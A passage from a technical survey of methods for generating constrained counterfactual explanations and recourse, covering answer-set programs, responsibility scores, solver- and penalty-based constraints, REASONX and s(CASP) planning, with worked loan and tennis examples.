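Two other generators from 2026 take their causal rules as given and enforce them exactly. In *PAR*, Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026) train a neural network that assigns a probability to each value of each changeable feature. To enforce the rule that more education requires a higher age, the program treats the two features as a pair, gives every forbidden pair of values a probability of zero, and picks the most likely remaining pair. All its counterfactuals on the Adult and German credit datasets obeyed the causal rules.

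Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, use rejection instead. Their program draws 10,000 records for each person, favouring typical approved records close to the original, and discards any that have the wrong label or break a causal rule. It kept 18.5 per cent on Adult and 18.1 per cent on the German data, and everyone in the test received at least one feasible counterfactual. Most rejected records had the wrong label. Of all the drawn records with the right label, 56.5 per cent on Adult and 89.3 per cent on the German data obeyed the causal rules, compared with 72.3 per cent and 80.3 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals. The researchers warn that stricter rules could leave too few records.

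Rejecting a record that breaks the rule avoids having to decide how to repair it, but PAR repairs such records. After generating a counterfactual, PAR tries to undo unnecessary changes, which can leave someone with more education at the same age. Its repair step then always restores the original education and never raises the age, so the 22-year-old with a new doctorate would lose the doctorate. Raising the age would also satisfy the rule, so restoring the education is the programmers' choice.

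Papers can disagree about the direction of causation and still impose the same constraint. PAR treats age as the cause of education, whereas Mahajan and colleagues treat education as the cause of age. Neither is quite right, because the two are linked only by the time that studying takes. Both papers require that education rise only if age does, but neither includes how long a degree takes. Their condition therefore allows a 22-year-old to become a 23-year-old with a doctorate.

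## Writing the rules as a logic program

Many of the methods described so far need new search code for each new kind of rule. Answer-set programming avoids this because the user writes down what counts as a solution, and a general-purpose program called a solver finds the solutions. Bertossi uses this approach to search for counterfactuals, so adding domain knowledge often requires only one more line in the program.

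### How to read an answer-set program

Here is a complete program:

```
monday.
tennis v chess :- monday, not holiday.
racket :- tennis.
```

The first line is the fact that today is Monday. The other two are rules, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and" and `v` means "or". On a Monday that is not a holiday, someone plays tennis or chess, and if she plays tennis, she brings a racket. The condition `not holiday` holds unless the program makes today a holiday.

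A solution, or stable model, is a list of statements that obeys every rule and contains nothing without a reason. This program has two, {monday, chess} and {monday, tennis, racket}. The list {monday, chess, racket} also obeys the rules, but nothing in the program gives a chess player a racket, so it is not a stable model. The formal test of a list has three steps:

1. Delete every rule with a condition `not p` where p is in the list.
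2. Erase all the remaining `not` conditions.
3. Check that the list obeys the rules that are left and that no smaller part of it does.

A rule with nothing to the left of `:-` is a hard constraint. Adding `:- chess.` discards every model in which she plays chess. A weak constraint, written with `:~`, expresses a preference, and the solver keeps the models that break the fewest weak constraints. Adding only `:~ racket.` leaves the chess model. With both lines, only the tennis model is left, and the solver returns it even though it breaks the weak constraint. These two kinds of constraint match the statisticians' hard and soft edits, so "more rooms usually mean more floor space" belongs in a weak constraint.

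### A program that searches for counterfactuals

Bertossi calls his programs counterfactual intervention programs. One of his main examples uses the tennis tree from earlier. The tree gives "yes" on a sunny day if the humidity is normal, on a rainy day if the wind is weak, and on every overcast day. The day to explain is again the sunny one with normal humidity and a weak wind. The version below follows his rules but uses plainer names. It begins with the possible values and the original day:

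```
outlook(sunny).  outlook(overcast).  outlook(rain).
humidity(high).  humidity(normal).
wind(strong).    wind(weak).
day(sunny, normal, weak, original).
```

Next comes the classifier. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, so W stands for any wind.

```
label(sunny, normal, W, yes) :- wind(W).
label(overcast, H, W, yes) :- humidity(H), wind(W).
label(rain, H, weak, yes) :- humidity(H).
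label(O, H, W, no) :- outlook(O), humidity(H), wind(W),
                      not label(O, H, W, yes).
```

The last of these rules gives "no" to every day that does not get a "yes". If the classifier is a neural network or another model too complex to write out, the program can call it as an external function and use only its outputs. Bertossi demonstrates this with the same tree, written as a short Python script.

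The search starts from the original day and continues from each changed version of it:

```
day(O, H, W, current) :- day(O, H, W, original).
day(O, H, W, current) :- day(O, H, W, changed).
```

The central rule changes one value. If the current day still has the label "yes", the program gives it a new outlook, a new humidity or a new wind:

```
day(O2, H, W, changed) v day(O, H2, W, changed) v day(O, H, W2, changed) :-
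    day(O, H, W, current), label(O, H, W, yes),
    new_outlook(O, H, W, O2), new_humidity(O, H, W, H2),
    new_wind(O, H, W, W2).
```

A few more rules, omitted here, make `new_outlook` pick exactly one outlook other than the current one, and do the same for humidity and wind. Different picks, or different choices among the three alternatives, can lead to different stable models.

When a change flips the label, the program marks the day as final. The search ends there, because the central rule applies only to days with the label "yes".

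```
day(O, H, W, final) :- day(O, H, W, changed), label(O, H, W, no).
```

Two hard constraints discard useless models. One forbids a return to the original day, and the other rejects models in which the label never flips.

```
:- day(O, H, W, changed), day(O, H, W, original).
flipped :- day(O, H, W, final).
:- not flipped.
```

Finally, the program collects the features that differ between the original day and the final one. The rule for outlook is

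```
differs(outlook) :- day(O, H, W, original), day(O2, H2, W2, final), O != O2.
```

and humidity and wind have rules of the same form. Counting these features gives the number of changes. A user who wants only the counterfactuals with the fewest changes adds the weak constraint `:~ differs(F).`

### Running the program

The program can change the humidity to high, which flips the label at once. It can also change the wind to strong, find that the label is still "yes", and then change the outlook to rain, which flips it. The tree gives "no" to four of the twelve possible days:

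| Day with the label "no" | Features changed | Reported by Bertossi |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, high humidity, weak wind | Humidity | Yes |
| Rain, normal humidity, strong wind | Outlook and wind | Yes |
| Sunny, high humidity, strong wind | Humidity and wind | No |
| Rain, high humidity, strong wind | All three | No |

The two days missing from his output both include an unnecessary change, so they add little. But under the printed rules, the program should also return the sunny day with high humidity and a strong wind, since it can change the wind and then the humidity. A fault described below prevents the program from reaching the rainy day with high humidity.

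One more line adds the rule that rain and strong wind never occur together:

```
:- day(rain, H, strong, current).
```

Bertossi reports that the program then returns only the sunny day with high humidity and a weak wind. He ran this test without the weak constraint on the number of changes. With that constraint, the program would have returned the same single answer even without the new line, so the test could not have shown the line's effect.

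A user can also query the models instead of reading through them. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) uses two kinds of query. A brave query returns what is true in at least one model, and a cautious query returns what is true in all of them. In the tennis example, a cautious query for features that always change returns nothing at first, because one counterfactual changes only humidity and another leaves it unchanged. Once the constraint excludes rain with strong wind, the query returns humidity. A lender could use a cautious query to check whether every route to approval involves a higher income.

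### The responsibility score

Bertossi also uses counterfactuals to measure how much each feature value contributed to a decision. Call a set of features a minimal flipping set if changing all of them can flip the label but changing only some of them cannot. The responsibility of a feature $F$ is

$$\text{resp}(F) = \max\left\{\frac{1}{|S|} : S \text{ is a minimal flipping set that contains } F\right\},$$

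or 0 if no such set contains it. In other words, it is one divided by the smallest number of changes that involve the feature, leaving out any with an unnecessary change. Chockler and Halpern devised the underlying measure to say how responsible a cause is for an outcome when other things also had to be different.

The tennis day has two minimal flipping sets, {humidity} and {outlook, wind}. Humidity therefore has a responsibility of 1, and outlook and wind have 1/2 each. Constraints can change these scores by making some counterfactuals impossible. The table includes the rule about rain and strong wind, as well as a region where sunny days never have high humidity.

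| Feature | No constraint | No rain with strong wind | No sun with high humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outlook | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Wind | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

If sunny days never have high humidity, the responsibility score of humidity, otherwise the highest of any feature, drops to zero. The tree checks humidity only on sunny days, when it is always normal, so humidity never affects a decision. The rainy day with high humidity and a strong wind is still possible, and its humidity differs from the original day's. This would give humidity a score of 1/3 if unnecessary changes counted, but rain and strong wind are enough to stop the game, so the change in humidity is unnecessary.

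The number of changes in a model is therefore not always a reliable guide to a feature's score. Another of Bertossi's examples has three yes/no features, and changing the second alone flips the label. The other two should score zero. Without the weak constraint, though, the program also returns a record with both the first and second features changed, which might suggest a score of 1/2 for the first. To avoid this mistake, a user has to check whether the label still flips without one of the changes.

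Constraints can also lower a score without reducing it to zero. In *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, Bertossi (2021) gives the example of a university database that lists two courses taught by John and his membership in the computing department. The answer to be explained is that John teaches something. Without a constraint, each course has a responsibility of 1/2, because changing the answer requires deleting both. If everyone listed under a department must teach one of its courses, deleting both courses also requires deleting John's department entry. Changing the answer then takes three deletions, so each course's responsibility falls to 1/3.

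### Two ways to stop age from falling

For a loan applicant, with the other features left out, the rule against lowering age is

```
:- applicant(Age, original), applicant(Age2, current), Age2 < Age.
```

This discards every model in which the applicant becomes younger than she was at the start. Bertossi also shows how to build the rule into the central one by adding a condition on the new age:

```
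... :- applicant(Age, current), ..., new_age(Age, Age2), Age2 > Age, ...
```

The program then never creates a younger applicant, which can save work. But the central rule needs a new value for every feature before it can change any of them. If the list of ages ends at 80, an 80-year-old has no higher age available. The rule never applies to her, and the program finds no counterfactual even if a larger bank balance would get her the loan. The separate constraint avoids this problem because it rules out a lower age but still allows her balance to change.

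Bertossi suggests a third option, which is to keep all the final records and mark as actionable those that meet extra conditions. A lender could give an applicant the marked records as advice and give an auditor the complete list.

### The rules in Mary's case

Bertossi attaches two pieces of knowledge to the example of Mary, whom a removals company would have hired as a man. One is that nobody over 80 counts as fit to lift heavy things. Ability to lift is the second entry in each record, so this becomes

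```
:- applicant(Code, yes, Gender, Weight, Height, Age, current), Age > 80.
```

The other is that any man who weighs more than 100 pounds and is under 70 can lift. The rule should read

```
applicant(Code, yes, male, Weight, Height, Age, current) :-
    applicant(Code, Lift, male, Weight, Height, Age, current),
    Weight > 100, Age < 70.
```

The printed version seems to contain a slip, because it has the variable for the old lifting value where the new record should have "male". A man whose record had a 0 for lifting would end up with a 0 for gender. *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020), an earlier version of the work, contains the same slip.

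Neither rule affects the switch of Mary's gender, because she is 28 and can already lift. For a woman recorded as unable to lift, the rule about men would change her lifting ability along with her gender. If the company accepted the altered record, an auditor could not tell which change had made the difference. The rule also treats men and women of the same weight differently, so an auditor would want evidence for it before using it in a discrimination test.

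### When one change at a time is not enough

The program changes one feature at a time, and constraints on current records apply to every record along the way. This can block a legitimate change that involves two features. Suppose a lender one-hot encodes marital status as two features, "single" and "married". The program has to change both to turn a single person into a married one. After the first change, the record has either two 1s or none, and the encoding rules forbid both, so the program can never complete the change.

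Bertossi discusses constraints for such columns, using a credit-risk estimate divided into five ranges. His example constraint forbids two of the columns from both holding a 1. With this constraint alone, the program can still change the range by removing the old 1 and then adding the new one. But it may also stop after removing the old 1 and return a record with no risk range.

Applying the constraint only to final records doesn't always fix the problem, because the search ends as soon as the label flips. Suppose the lender's classifier uses only marital status. It subtracts 10 points for a 1 under "single", adds 20 for a 1 under "married", and approves anyone with a score of zero or more.

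| Single | Married | Score | Label | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | Refuse | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve | No |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Approve | No |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | Approve | Yes |

Whichever column the program changes first, it reaches an impossible record with the label "approve" and stops. The constraint then discards that record, and the program reports no counterfactual, although getting married would be enough for approval. It is better to treat marital status as one feature with the values "single" and "married", and to convert it into columns only when calling the classifier.

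Features that are separate but linked need a different solution. Bertossi and Reyes imagine a region where high temperature always comes with normal humidity, and medium or low temperature with high humidity. They remove humidity from the features that can be changed directly and add rules that set it according to the temperature. As printed, these rules use a variable for the new record's temperature that does not appear in their conditions, which answer-set programs do not allow.

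Putting the right temperature there is not enough. The rules mark the corrected day only as current, but the search ends only at days marked as changed, so a corrected day with the label "no" would never count as a counterfactual. The uncorrected day also stays in the model. Writing the new temperature and its matching humidity into the same alternative of the central rule is safer, because the program then changes both at once.

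The central rule also has a more serious fault, which can make the program miss counterfactuals even without domain constraints. Suppose that three yes/no features all start at 0 and the label flips only when all three are 1. The program changes the first feature and then the second, which gives (1, 1, 0). The central rule now requires another change, and one option is to switch the second feature back, which gives (1, 0, 0). That record is already in the model from the first change, so the rule is satisfied. Because a stable model contains only what is needed to satisfy the rules, the program never adds (1, 1, 1).

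With only yes/no features, the program can never make more than two changes. The constraint against returning to the original record does not remove this limit, because the program is returning to an intermediate record. With features that have three or more values, the program can sometimes avoid the limit by picking a value other than the previous one.

The results of Bertossi and Reyes fit this diagnosis. They use a naive Bayes classifier, which combines separate probabilities for outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Their listed probabilities give 11 of the 36 possible days the label "no", but they report only ten counterfactuals. Tracing the rules by hand shows that the program cannot reach the sunny day with high temperature, high humidity and a strong wind. The omission is harmless in their example, where changing humidity alone is enough, but an applicant who needed three yes/no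 changes would be told that she had no options.

The program avoids all these problems if it first chooses a complete record and then runs the classifier on it, as Iakovets and colleagues do in their own answer-set program. The constraints then apply only to records that the program might return.

### A score based on probabilities

The responsibility score does not depend on how many of a feature's values would flip the label. If an applicant could have any of 100 occupations and exactly one would get her the loan, her occupation has a responsibility of 1. It would have the same score if all 99 other occupations got her the loan.

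*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) proposes scores that average over the possible values. Let $L$ be 1 for the label to explain and 0 for the other label. The simpler score for a feature $F$ of a record $x$ is

$$\text{Counter}(x, F) = L(x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x') \mid x' \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on every feature except } F\bigr].$$

If the 100 occupations are equally likely and only one leads to approval, the average label is 0.99 and the score is 0.01. If every occupation except her own leads to approval, the score is 0.99.

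This score is zero when no single change can flip the label. The fuller version therefore allows some other features to change first, as long as the label stays the same. It then computes the average difference for $F$ and divides it by one plus the number of other features changed. The final score is the highest value obtained with the smallest number of other changes that gives a result above zero. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later account of this score, points out that two features that can each flip the label alone may now have different scores.

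A constraint affects these scores by changing the probabilities. Bertossi gives the example of a bank where nobody under 20 has an overdraft above 50,000 dollars. Two yes/no features, one for being under 20 and one for having such an overdraft, give four combinations. If all four start out equally likely, the constraint rules out one and leaves three with a total probability of 3/4. Dividing each remaining probability by this total raises it from 1/4 to 1/3.

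| Older than 20 | Overdraft above $50,000 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 0 |

Suppose the bank's classifier refuses only customers who are over 20 and have such an overdraft. The age score for one of them is calculated from the records with the same overdraft. Without the constraint, there are two equally likely records, one refused and one approved, so age scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The constraint removes the approved record, because that customer cannot exist, and age then scores 1 − 1 = 0. The overdraft scores 1/2 both times, because the constraint doesn't affect the two records for people over 20.

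The constraint matters here because the starting probabilities ignore how age and overdrafts are related. If the probabilities came from a sample of real customers, none of whom broke the rule, the impossible record would already have probability zero.

Ordinary answer-set solvers are poorly suited to computing such scores. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals and Explanations*, Bertossi (2021) notes that the most widely used form of answer-set programming offers little support for probabilities, and he recommends trying probabilistic extensions. For their weather classifier, Bertossi and Reyes had to enter probabilities as whole percentages because their solver, DLV, works with integers.

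### Complexity and limits

Bertossi proves that computing responsibility can be hard even when the classifier is fast. For some classifiers with yes/no features, deciding whether a feature's responsibility exceeds a given value is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof starts from a known hard problem about databases and turns each database entry into a feature that records whether the entry is present.

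As printed, the theorem measures difficulty partly by the size of the set of all records. That set doubles with each added yes/no feature, and a program with enough time to go through it could test every record. The result therefore makes sense only if difficulty is measured by the number of features.

Answer-set programs that use "or" can express even harder problems. Bertossi argues that his do not, because the alternatives in the central rule never lead to one another in a circle. The argument fails as printed because they can. From the original tennis day, the program can change either the outlook to overcast or the wind to strong, and two further changes turn either result into the other. Even without that argument, finding a counterfactual with at most a given number of changes is no harder than NP, because anyone can check a proposed record by counting its changes and running the classifier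 once.

The method also requires every feature to have a finite list of values, so incomes and balances must be divided into bands. The program treats these bands as unordered categories unless the user adds rules to order them. The number of possible records also grows quickly, from 12 in the tennis example and 36 in the one with temperature to $10^{20}$ for twenty features with ten values each. Bertossi acknowledged in 2020 that searching the whole space might be impractical.

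The runs shown by Bertossi and by Bertossi and Reyes use classifiers with only three or four features, and neither paper reports running times, so their examples show how to write the rules but not how well the method scales. *Why this and not that?* (2025) goes further, using an answer-set program with weak constraints to produce a related kind of explanation for decision trees built from three real-world datasets.

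Bertossi suggests two ways to reduce the search. The first is to limit how many features may change together, which loses none of the best counterfactuals as long as they fall within the limit. The second is to consider only records that appear in a sample of the data, but this would also rule out every possible person the sample misses.

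## Other ways to state and enforce the rules

Answer-set programs treat every feature as a list of separate values, which suits occupations better than incomes. Other tools work directly with numbers or with the classifier's gradient. Some forbid violations of the rules, while others only discourage them.

### One pair of rules in three forms

For example, the rule that nobody under 23 has a master's degree is a consistency constraint, and the rule that education cannot fall is an actionability constraint. Education is coded as 1 for school, 2 for a bachelor's degree and 3 for a master's. The original education is $e$, and the altered record has education $e'$ and age $a'$.

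An integer-programming solver needs linear inequalities, so the first form uses one-hot encoding, with the columns $s'$, $b'$ and $m'$:

$$s' + b' + m' = 1, \qquad e' = s' + 2b' + 3m', \qquad a' \geq 23\,m', \qquad e' \geq e.$$

The age must be at least 23 if $m' = 1$ and at least zero if $m' = 0$. The columns must hold whole numbers, because otherwise the rule would allow a 20-year-old with $m' = 20/23$, a fraction of a master's degree.

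An SMT solver, such as the one Asael and colleagues use, accepts the rules almost as people would say them:

$$(e' = 3 \Rightarrow a' \geq 23) \;\wedge\; (e' \geq e).$$

The third form is a penalty, which a gradient-based search adds to the quantity it minimises:

$$\mu\,\bigl(m' \max(0,\, 23 - a') + \max(0,\, e - e')\bigr).$$

With either of the first two forms, every record the solver returns obeys both rules. If no suitable record exists, a solver that also has the classifier's formula can prove it. With the penalty, a returned record may break a rule, and there is no guarantee of such a proof.

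Suppose a 21-year-old with a bachelor's degree needs a master's to get a loan. In the loan example, the median absolute deviation of age is ten years, so raising her age by two years adds 0.2 to the distance. Leaving her age at 21 instead adds a penalty of $2\mu$. If $\mu$ is below 0.1, the penalty is smaller than the added distance, and the search returns the impossible 21-year-old with a master's degree.

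Squaring the shortfall in age gives a smoother function, but then the best record always breaks the rule slightly. At $\mu = 1$ its age is 22.95, about 18 days short, and a larger $\mu$ reduces the shortfall but never to zero. Gradient descent can also get stuck at a worse record.

A penalty suits a soft rule. A few people finish a master's degree at 21, and a penalty discourages such records without ruling them out. Solvers can handle soft rules too. Answer-set programs, for example, express them as weak constraints.

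### Early systems: MACE and GeCo

In 2020, Karimi, Barthe, Balle and Valera introduced MACE, which uses an SMT solver to search for counterfactuals. The method combines the classifier, the rules and a limit on distance in one formula, and the solver checks whether any record satisfies it. The program then adjusts the limit and runs the solver again.

For the 40-year-old loan applicant with her age fixed, the solver would find a record within a distance of 1 and another within 0.5, but prove that none exists within 0.25. The next limit to try is 0.375. Each check halves the remaining range, so ten checks determine the distance to the nearest counterfactual to within 0.001.

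The solver needs the classifier's full contents, and large models produce formulas that are slow to solve. *CFGs* (Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, 2024) also points out that MACE assumes features are independent, so a higher salary would leave savings unchanged. This is a limit of MACE, not of SMT, since a formula can include an equation for savings.

GeCo, the 2021 system that can restrict linked features to value pairs found in the data, instead uses a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly alters and recombines candidate records and keeps the best. Its constraint language also has if-then conditions that compare the altered record with the original, so it can express both rules about education. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, but it cannot prove that a person has no recourse.

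### Questions to a decision tree

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about decision trees. Each path from the top of a tree to a label is a set of linear inequalities, such as "income below 60,000 and age above 30". The user's rules have the same form, so the tool can combine them with the paths using constraint logic programming, which adds a solver for inequalities to ordinary logical rules.

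A query consists of seven operators:

| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| `inst` | The tree's paths to a chosen label, with at least a chosen confidence |
| `{U}` | The user's own constraints |
| `cross` | Every way of combining the conditions from several results |
| `sat` | Only the combinations that have a solution |
| `π` | What those combinations imply about chosen features |
| `inf` | The combinations with a distance made as small as possible |
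| `relax` | The combinations with each strict inequality tightened by a tiny margin |

Every operator returns sets of linear inequalities, so the result of one query can go into the next.

State and colleagues give the example of a tree that assigns label 0 if $x_1 + x_2 < 5$ and label 1 otherwise. The original record is (2, 2), and $x_1$ cannot change. A query for counterfactuals works as follows:

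1. `inst` supplies $x_1 + x_2 < 5$ for the original record and $x'_1 + x'_2 \geq 5$ for the altered one.
2. `{U}` supplies $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 2$ and $x'_1 = x_1$.
3. `cross` combines all these conditions, and `sat` confirms that they have a solution.
4. `π` reduces them to conditions on the altered record, which are $x'_1 = 2$ and $x'_2 \geq 3$.
5. If the user wants the nearest counterfactual, `inf` adds the minimum distance, which gives $x'_2 = 3$.

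Step 4 describes all the counterfactuals at once, whereas DiCE would return a few separate points.

The original record can also be incomplete. If the user gives only $x_1 = 2$, the query covers everyone with that value and the label 0, and the counterfactuals are still those with $x'_2 \geq 3$. But there is no longer a nearest pair of records, because an original $x_2$ can get ever closer to 3 without reaching it. The `relax` operator stops it a tiny distance short. (The paper prints the final values of the two records the wrong way round.)

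Users can ask about groups by giving incomplete records. *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical 35-year-old whose credit application has failed. She asks for two ways to get at least 10,000 euros, and the tool lists paying off her car lease and being 45. The second option makes her suspicious, so she asks about everyone with her profile who is 35 or younger and learns that the model refuses all of them. A single counterfactual could show only that age mattered in her case.

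A query can also involve two models. State and colleagues trained one tree on each half of the Adult census data to imitate a model before and after retraining. For a 61-year-old man, the first tree predicted a high income if his capital gains were just above 5,095.5, but the second required more than 5,119. Advice to reach 5,100 would have stopped working after the update. A query over both trees returns only changes that work for both.

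The user's constraints must be linear and all hold at once. An if-then rule therefore needs either the 0/1 columns shown earlier or two separate queries. For the rule about master's degrees, one query would cover people without the degree and the other people aged 23 or older.

When REASONX minimises distance, it gives the nearest counterfactual for each path, and the user has to compare them. It also chooses one set of values for the categorical features, so it can miss an equally close counterfactual with, for example, a different occupation.

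### What an approximate tree loses

If the real model is not a decision tree, REASONX uses a surrogate tree trained to imitate it. State and colleagues tested this on 100 records from the Adult data and compared it with DiCE. The distances below are from each record to its nearest counterfactual, averaged across records.

| Method | Records with an answer | Distance, no rules | Distance, race and sex fixed |
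|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, five counterfactuals per record | 100% | 0.821 | 0.532 |
| REASONX, tree of depth 3 | 96% | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| REASONX, tree of depth 5 | 96% | 0.047 | 0.047 |

REASONX was also faster in most tests. With race and sex fixed, it took 0.05 seconds per record at depth 3 and 0.26 seconds at depth 5, while DiCE took 1.68 seconds.

Part of the gap in distance arises because DiCE again missed the nearest counterfactuals, as shown by its lower average distance when race and sex were fixed. The comparison also favors REASONX because it measures the distance to the tree's boundary, whether or not the real model makes the same prediction there.

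The two trees matched the real model on 92.1 and 94.8 per cent of held-out records. That is a high rate for ordinary records, but the nearest counterfactual lies on the tree's boundary, where a small error matters most. Suppose a surrogate for the lender's model puts the required bank balance at 29,000 instead of 30,000. It might match the lender's decisions on nearly every past applicant, but anyone who raised their balance to 29,000 would still be 5,000 points short.

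REASONX can catch such errors by running the real model on the suggested record. For a range of records, it draws 10,000 at random and reports what percentage get the wanted label. In one example from the Adult data, 99.82 per cent did. This check flags bad advice but does not replace it. The real model may still have a counterfactual when the tree has none.

A local surrogate trained only on records similar to the original can match the real model closely and still fail to produce a counterfactual. On a German credit dataset, surrogate decision trees trained this way matched the real model 95.2 per cent of the time but produced a counterfactual for only 65 per cent of records. State and colleagues attribute the missing counterfactuals to training records that all lay on the same side of the real model's decision boundary. They had also varied only the continuous features when generating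 those records, which in effect made all the other features immutable.

### Planning the changes in order

A counterfactual describes the state a person needs to reach, but she may also need to know what to do first. *Counterfactual Explanation Generation with s(CASP)* (Dasgupta, Shakerin and colleagues, 2023) uses an answer-set system that starts from a question and works backwards through the rules. Most answer-set solvers first write out each rule for every combination of values. s(CASP) skips this step, so a feature such as income can remain a range of numbers.

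s(CASP) also works out when each rule fails. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a balance below 60,000 and anyone with a credit score below 620. Asked when the lender would not refuse John, the system derives that he needs a balance of at least 60,000 and a score of at least 620. It returns a proof tree with each answer, which lists the rules and values that led to it.

In a test on the Adult data, the researchers looked for changes that would lead to a prediction of high income for a 28-year-old man who had never married, keeping his education and capital gains fixed. No single change was enough, but two together were. According to the printed rules, these were becoming married and becoming a husband, and another rule requires them to occur together.

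A learning program inferred these rules from the data, and some are false. As printed, they imply that nobody under 28 is a husband and that everyone over 29 has been married. Proofs based on such rules are logically correct but can still exclude real people.

The CFGs framework uses s(CASP) to plan a sequence of changes:

1. Start from the person's record and check whether it has the wanted label.
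2. If not, try a permitted action that leads to a record the program has not visited. A direct action changes one feature, and a causal action applies a consequence rule.
3. If the new record breaks a causal rule, try causal actions to repair it, then direct ones.
4. If no action is left, go back a step and try another.
5. Repeat until a consistent record has the wanted label.

*P2C* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a plan with the example of John, who has a balance of 40,000 dollars, a debt of 5,000 and a credit score of 599. The lender uses the two refusal rules above. John cannot set his credit score directly, but clearing his debt raises it to 620.

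| Step | Balance | Debt | Credit score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40,000 | 5,000 | 599 | Refuse: both figures are too low |
| John raises his balance | 60,000 | 5,000 | 599 | Refuse: the score is too low |
| John clears his debt | 60,000 | 0 | 599 | The record breaks the rule about debt and scores |
| His score rises as a result | 60,000 | 0 | 620 | Approve |

P2C counts only the two changes John makes himself as effort, since the third follows automatically. But the plan leaves out where the 5,000 comes from. If John pays the debt from his savings, his balance falls to 55,000 and the lender refuses him again. He would have to save 65,000 first, or clear the debt before building up his balance. The 2023 paper warns that clearing debts can reduce savings, but the rules in this example omit that effect.

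For CFGs, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that any path the program returns starts from the original record, ends at one with the desired label and goes only through consistent records. In the proof, they first remove the temporary inconsistent records, such as the third row above. They do not prove that the path is the shortest, so P2C searches for the counterfactual that takes the least effort before planning a path to it.

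A path can also satisfy the theorem and still be bad advice. In the CFGs paper's introductory example, an applicant gets a loan by lengthening its term and putting over 1,000 Deutsche marks in a new account. In the experiments, almost the same changes to almost the same record turn someone from a good credit risk into a bad one. The learned rules described people with good ratings, so the program looked for changes that would remove a good rating.

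Running time depends mainly on how many features and values the rules involve. In *Causally Constrained Counterfactual Generation using ASP* (Dasgupta, Shakerin and colleagues, 2024), the average time per counterfactual ranged from 14 milliseconds to 3.9 seconds on six datasets. On the Adult dataset, it was 0.29 seconds with rules using six features and 2.9 seconds with rules using twelve. When a model is not already a set of rules, P2C learns rules that imitate it, and P2C then has the same weakness as a surrogate tree.

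### Counting meaningful edits

All the methods described so far need a measure of distance, and the usual one treats every change of category as equally large. A concept hierarchy can make some changes larger than others. Suppose it places nurses and midwives under "health worker", pilots under "transport worker", and both groups under "worker". Getting from nurse to midwife then takes two steps, one up and one down, while getting to pilot takes four. A search that counts steps would therefore suggest the change to midwife first.

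An ontology is a formal description of concepts and the relations between them. It lets a program describe even an image as a set of concepts, such as a bed, a lamp and a window. The program can then add, remove or replace concepts to find the smallest edit that changes the label. Replacing the bed with a sofa might turn "bedroom" into "living room", which is much more informative to a person than a list of altered pixels.

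*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image classifiers. It selects edits that are theoretically guaranteed to be optimal, and an existing image-editing model makes them one at a time. The method needs no additional training.

A hierarchy gives some changes a lower penalty than others but doesn't forbid any. "Adult" and "child" may be neighbours under "person", yet no adult can become a child. An ontology can include a consistency constraint that nobody is both at once, but the search still needs an actionability constraint to rule out changing an adult into a child.

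### Changing the model instead of the search

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, build the constraints into the classifier's training. In each round, the program searches for counterfactuals to the current model and penalises the model if they look unlike real records with the wanted label. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals from the same search as examples to train the model to resist misleading inputs.

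The user can limit a feature's range or declare it immutable. In an illustration with age and debt, protecting age makes the model rely on it less. In the researchers' experiments, protecting features reduced the change needed to reach a counterfactual by 19 per cent on average. Counterfactuals' distance from real data, a measure of implausibility, also fell by up to 90 per cent.

The loan example shows how retraining the model differs from locking a feature during the search. With her age locked, the 60-year-old applicant still needed a balance of 80,000. If retraining halved the weight on age and left the rest of the model alone, a balance of 55,000 would be enough.

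Retraining changes the decisions themselves and may make the model less accurate if age helps predict repayment. It also does not guarantee that any particular applicant has recourse. Altmeyer and colleagues limit their constraints to single features, so these constraints cannot express the rule that links a master's degree to age.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they guarantee and in how much of the model they need to see.

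| Method | Rules it can express | Guarantee | Access to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | Linear inequalities | Rules hold; nearest record or proof that none exists | Full, in linear form | Many whole-number features slow it down |
| SMT search | Logic and arithmetic | The same, to a chosen precision | Full | Large models slow it down |
| Penalties | Any rule with a smooth measure of violation | None | Gradient | Someone must tune the weights |
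| GeCo | Linked groups and if-then conditions | Rules hold | Outputs only | Many runs of the model |
| REASONX | Linear constraints on one or more records | Rules hold; nearest record for each path of the tree | A tree, or outputs to train one | Deep trees slow it down |
| s(CASP) and CFGs | Logical and causal rules | Every path obeys the rules | Rules, or outputs to learn them | More features and values slow it down |
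| Concept edits | A hierarchy of meanings | Cheapest edits | Outputs only | Someone must build the hierarchy |
| Counterfactual training | Limits on single features | None for an individual | Control of training | A search in every round of training |

A lender with a linear model or a small tree can run an exact solver, so it has little reason to use penalties instead. An outsider who sees only a model's outputs cannot get proofs about the real model.

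Someone with an existing search program may prefer to leave it unchanged and filter out infeasible results afterwards. Every result that passes the filter obeys the rules, but sometimes none pass, as happened with DiCE's counterfactuals on the Adult dataset in tests by Asael and colleagues. Even when some pass, the nearest feasible record may not be among them. The perturb-and-project method loses fewer candidates because it repairs infeasible records instead of discarding them.

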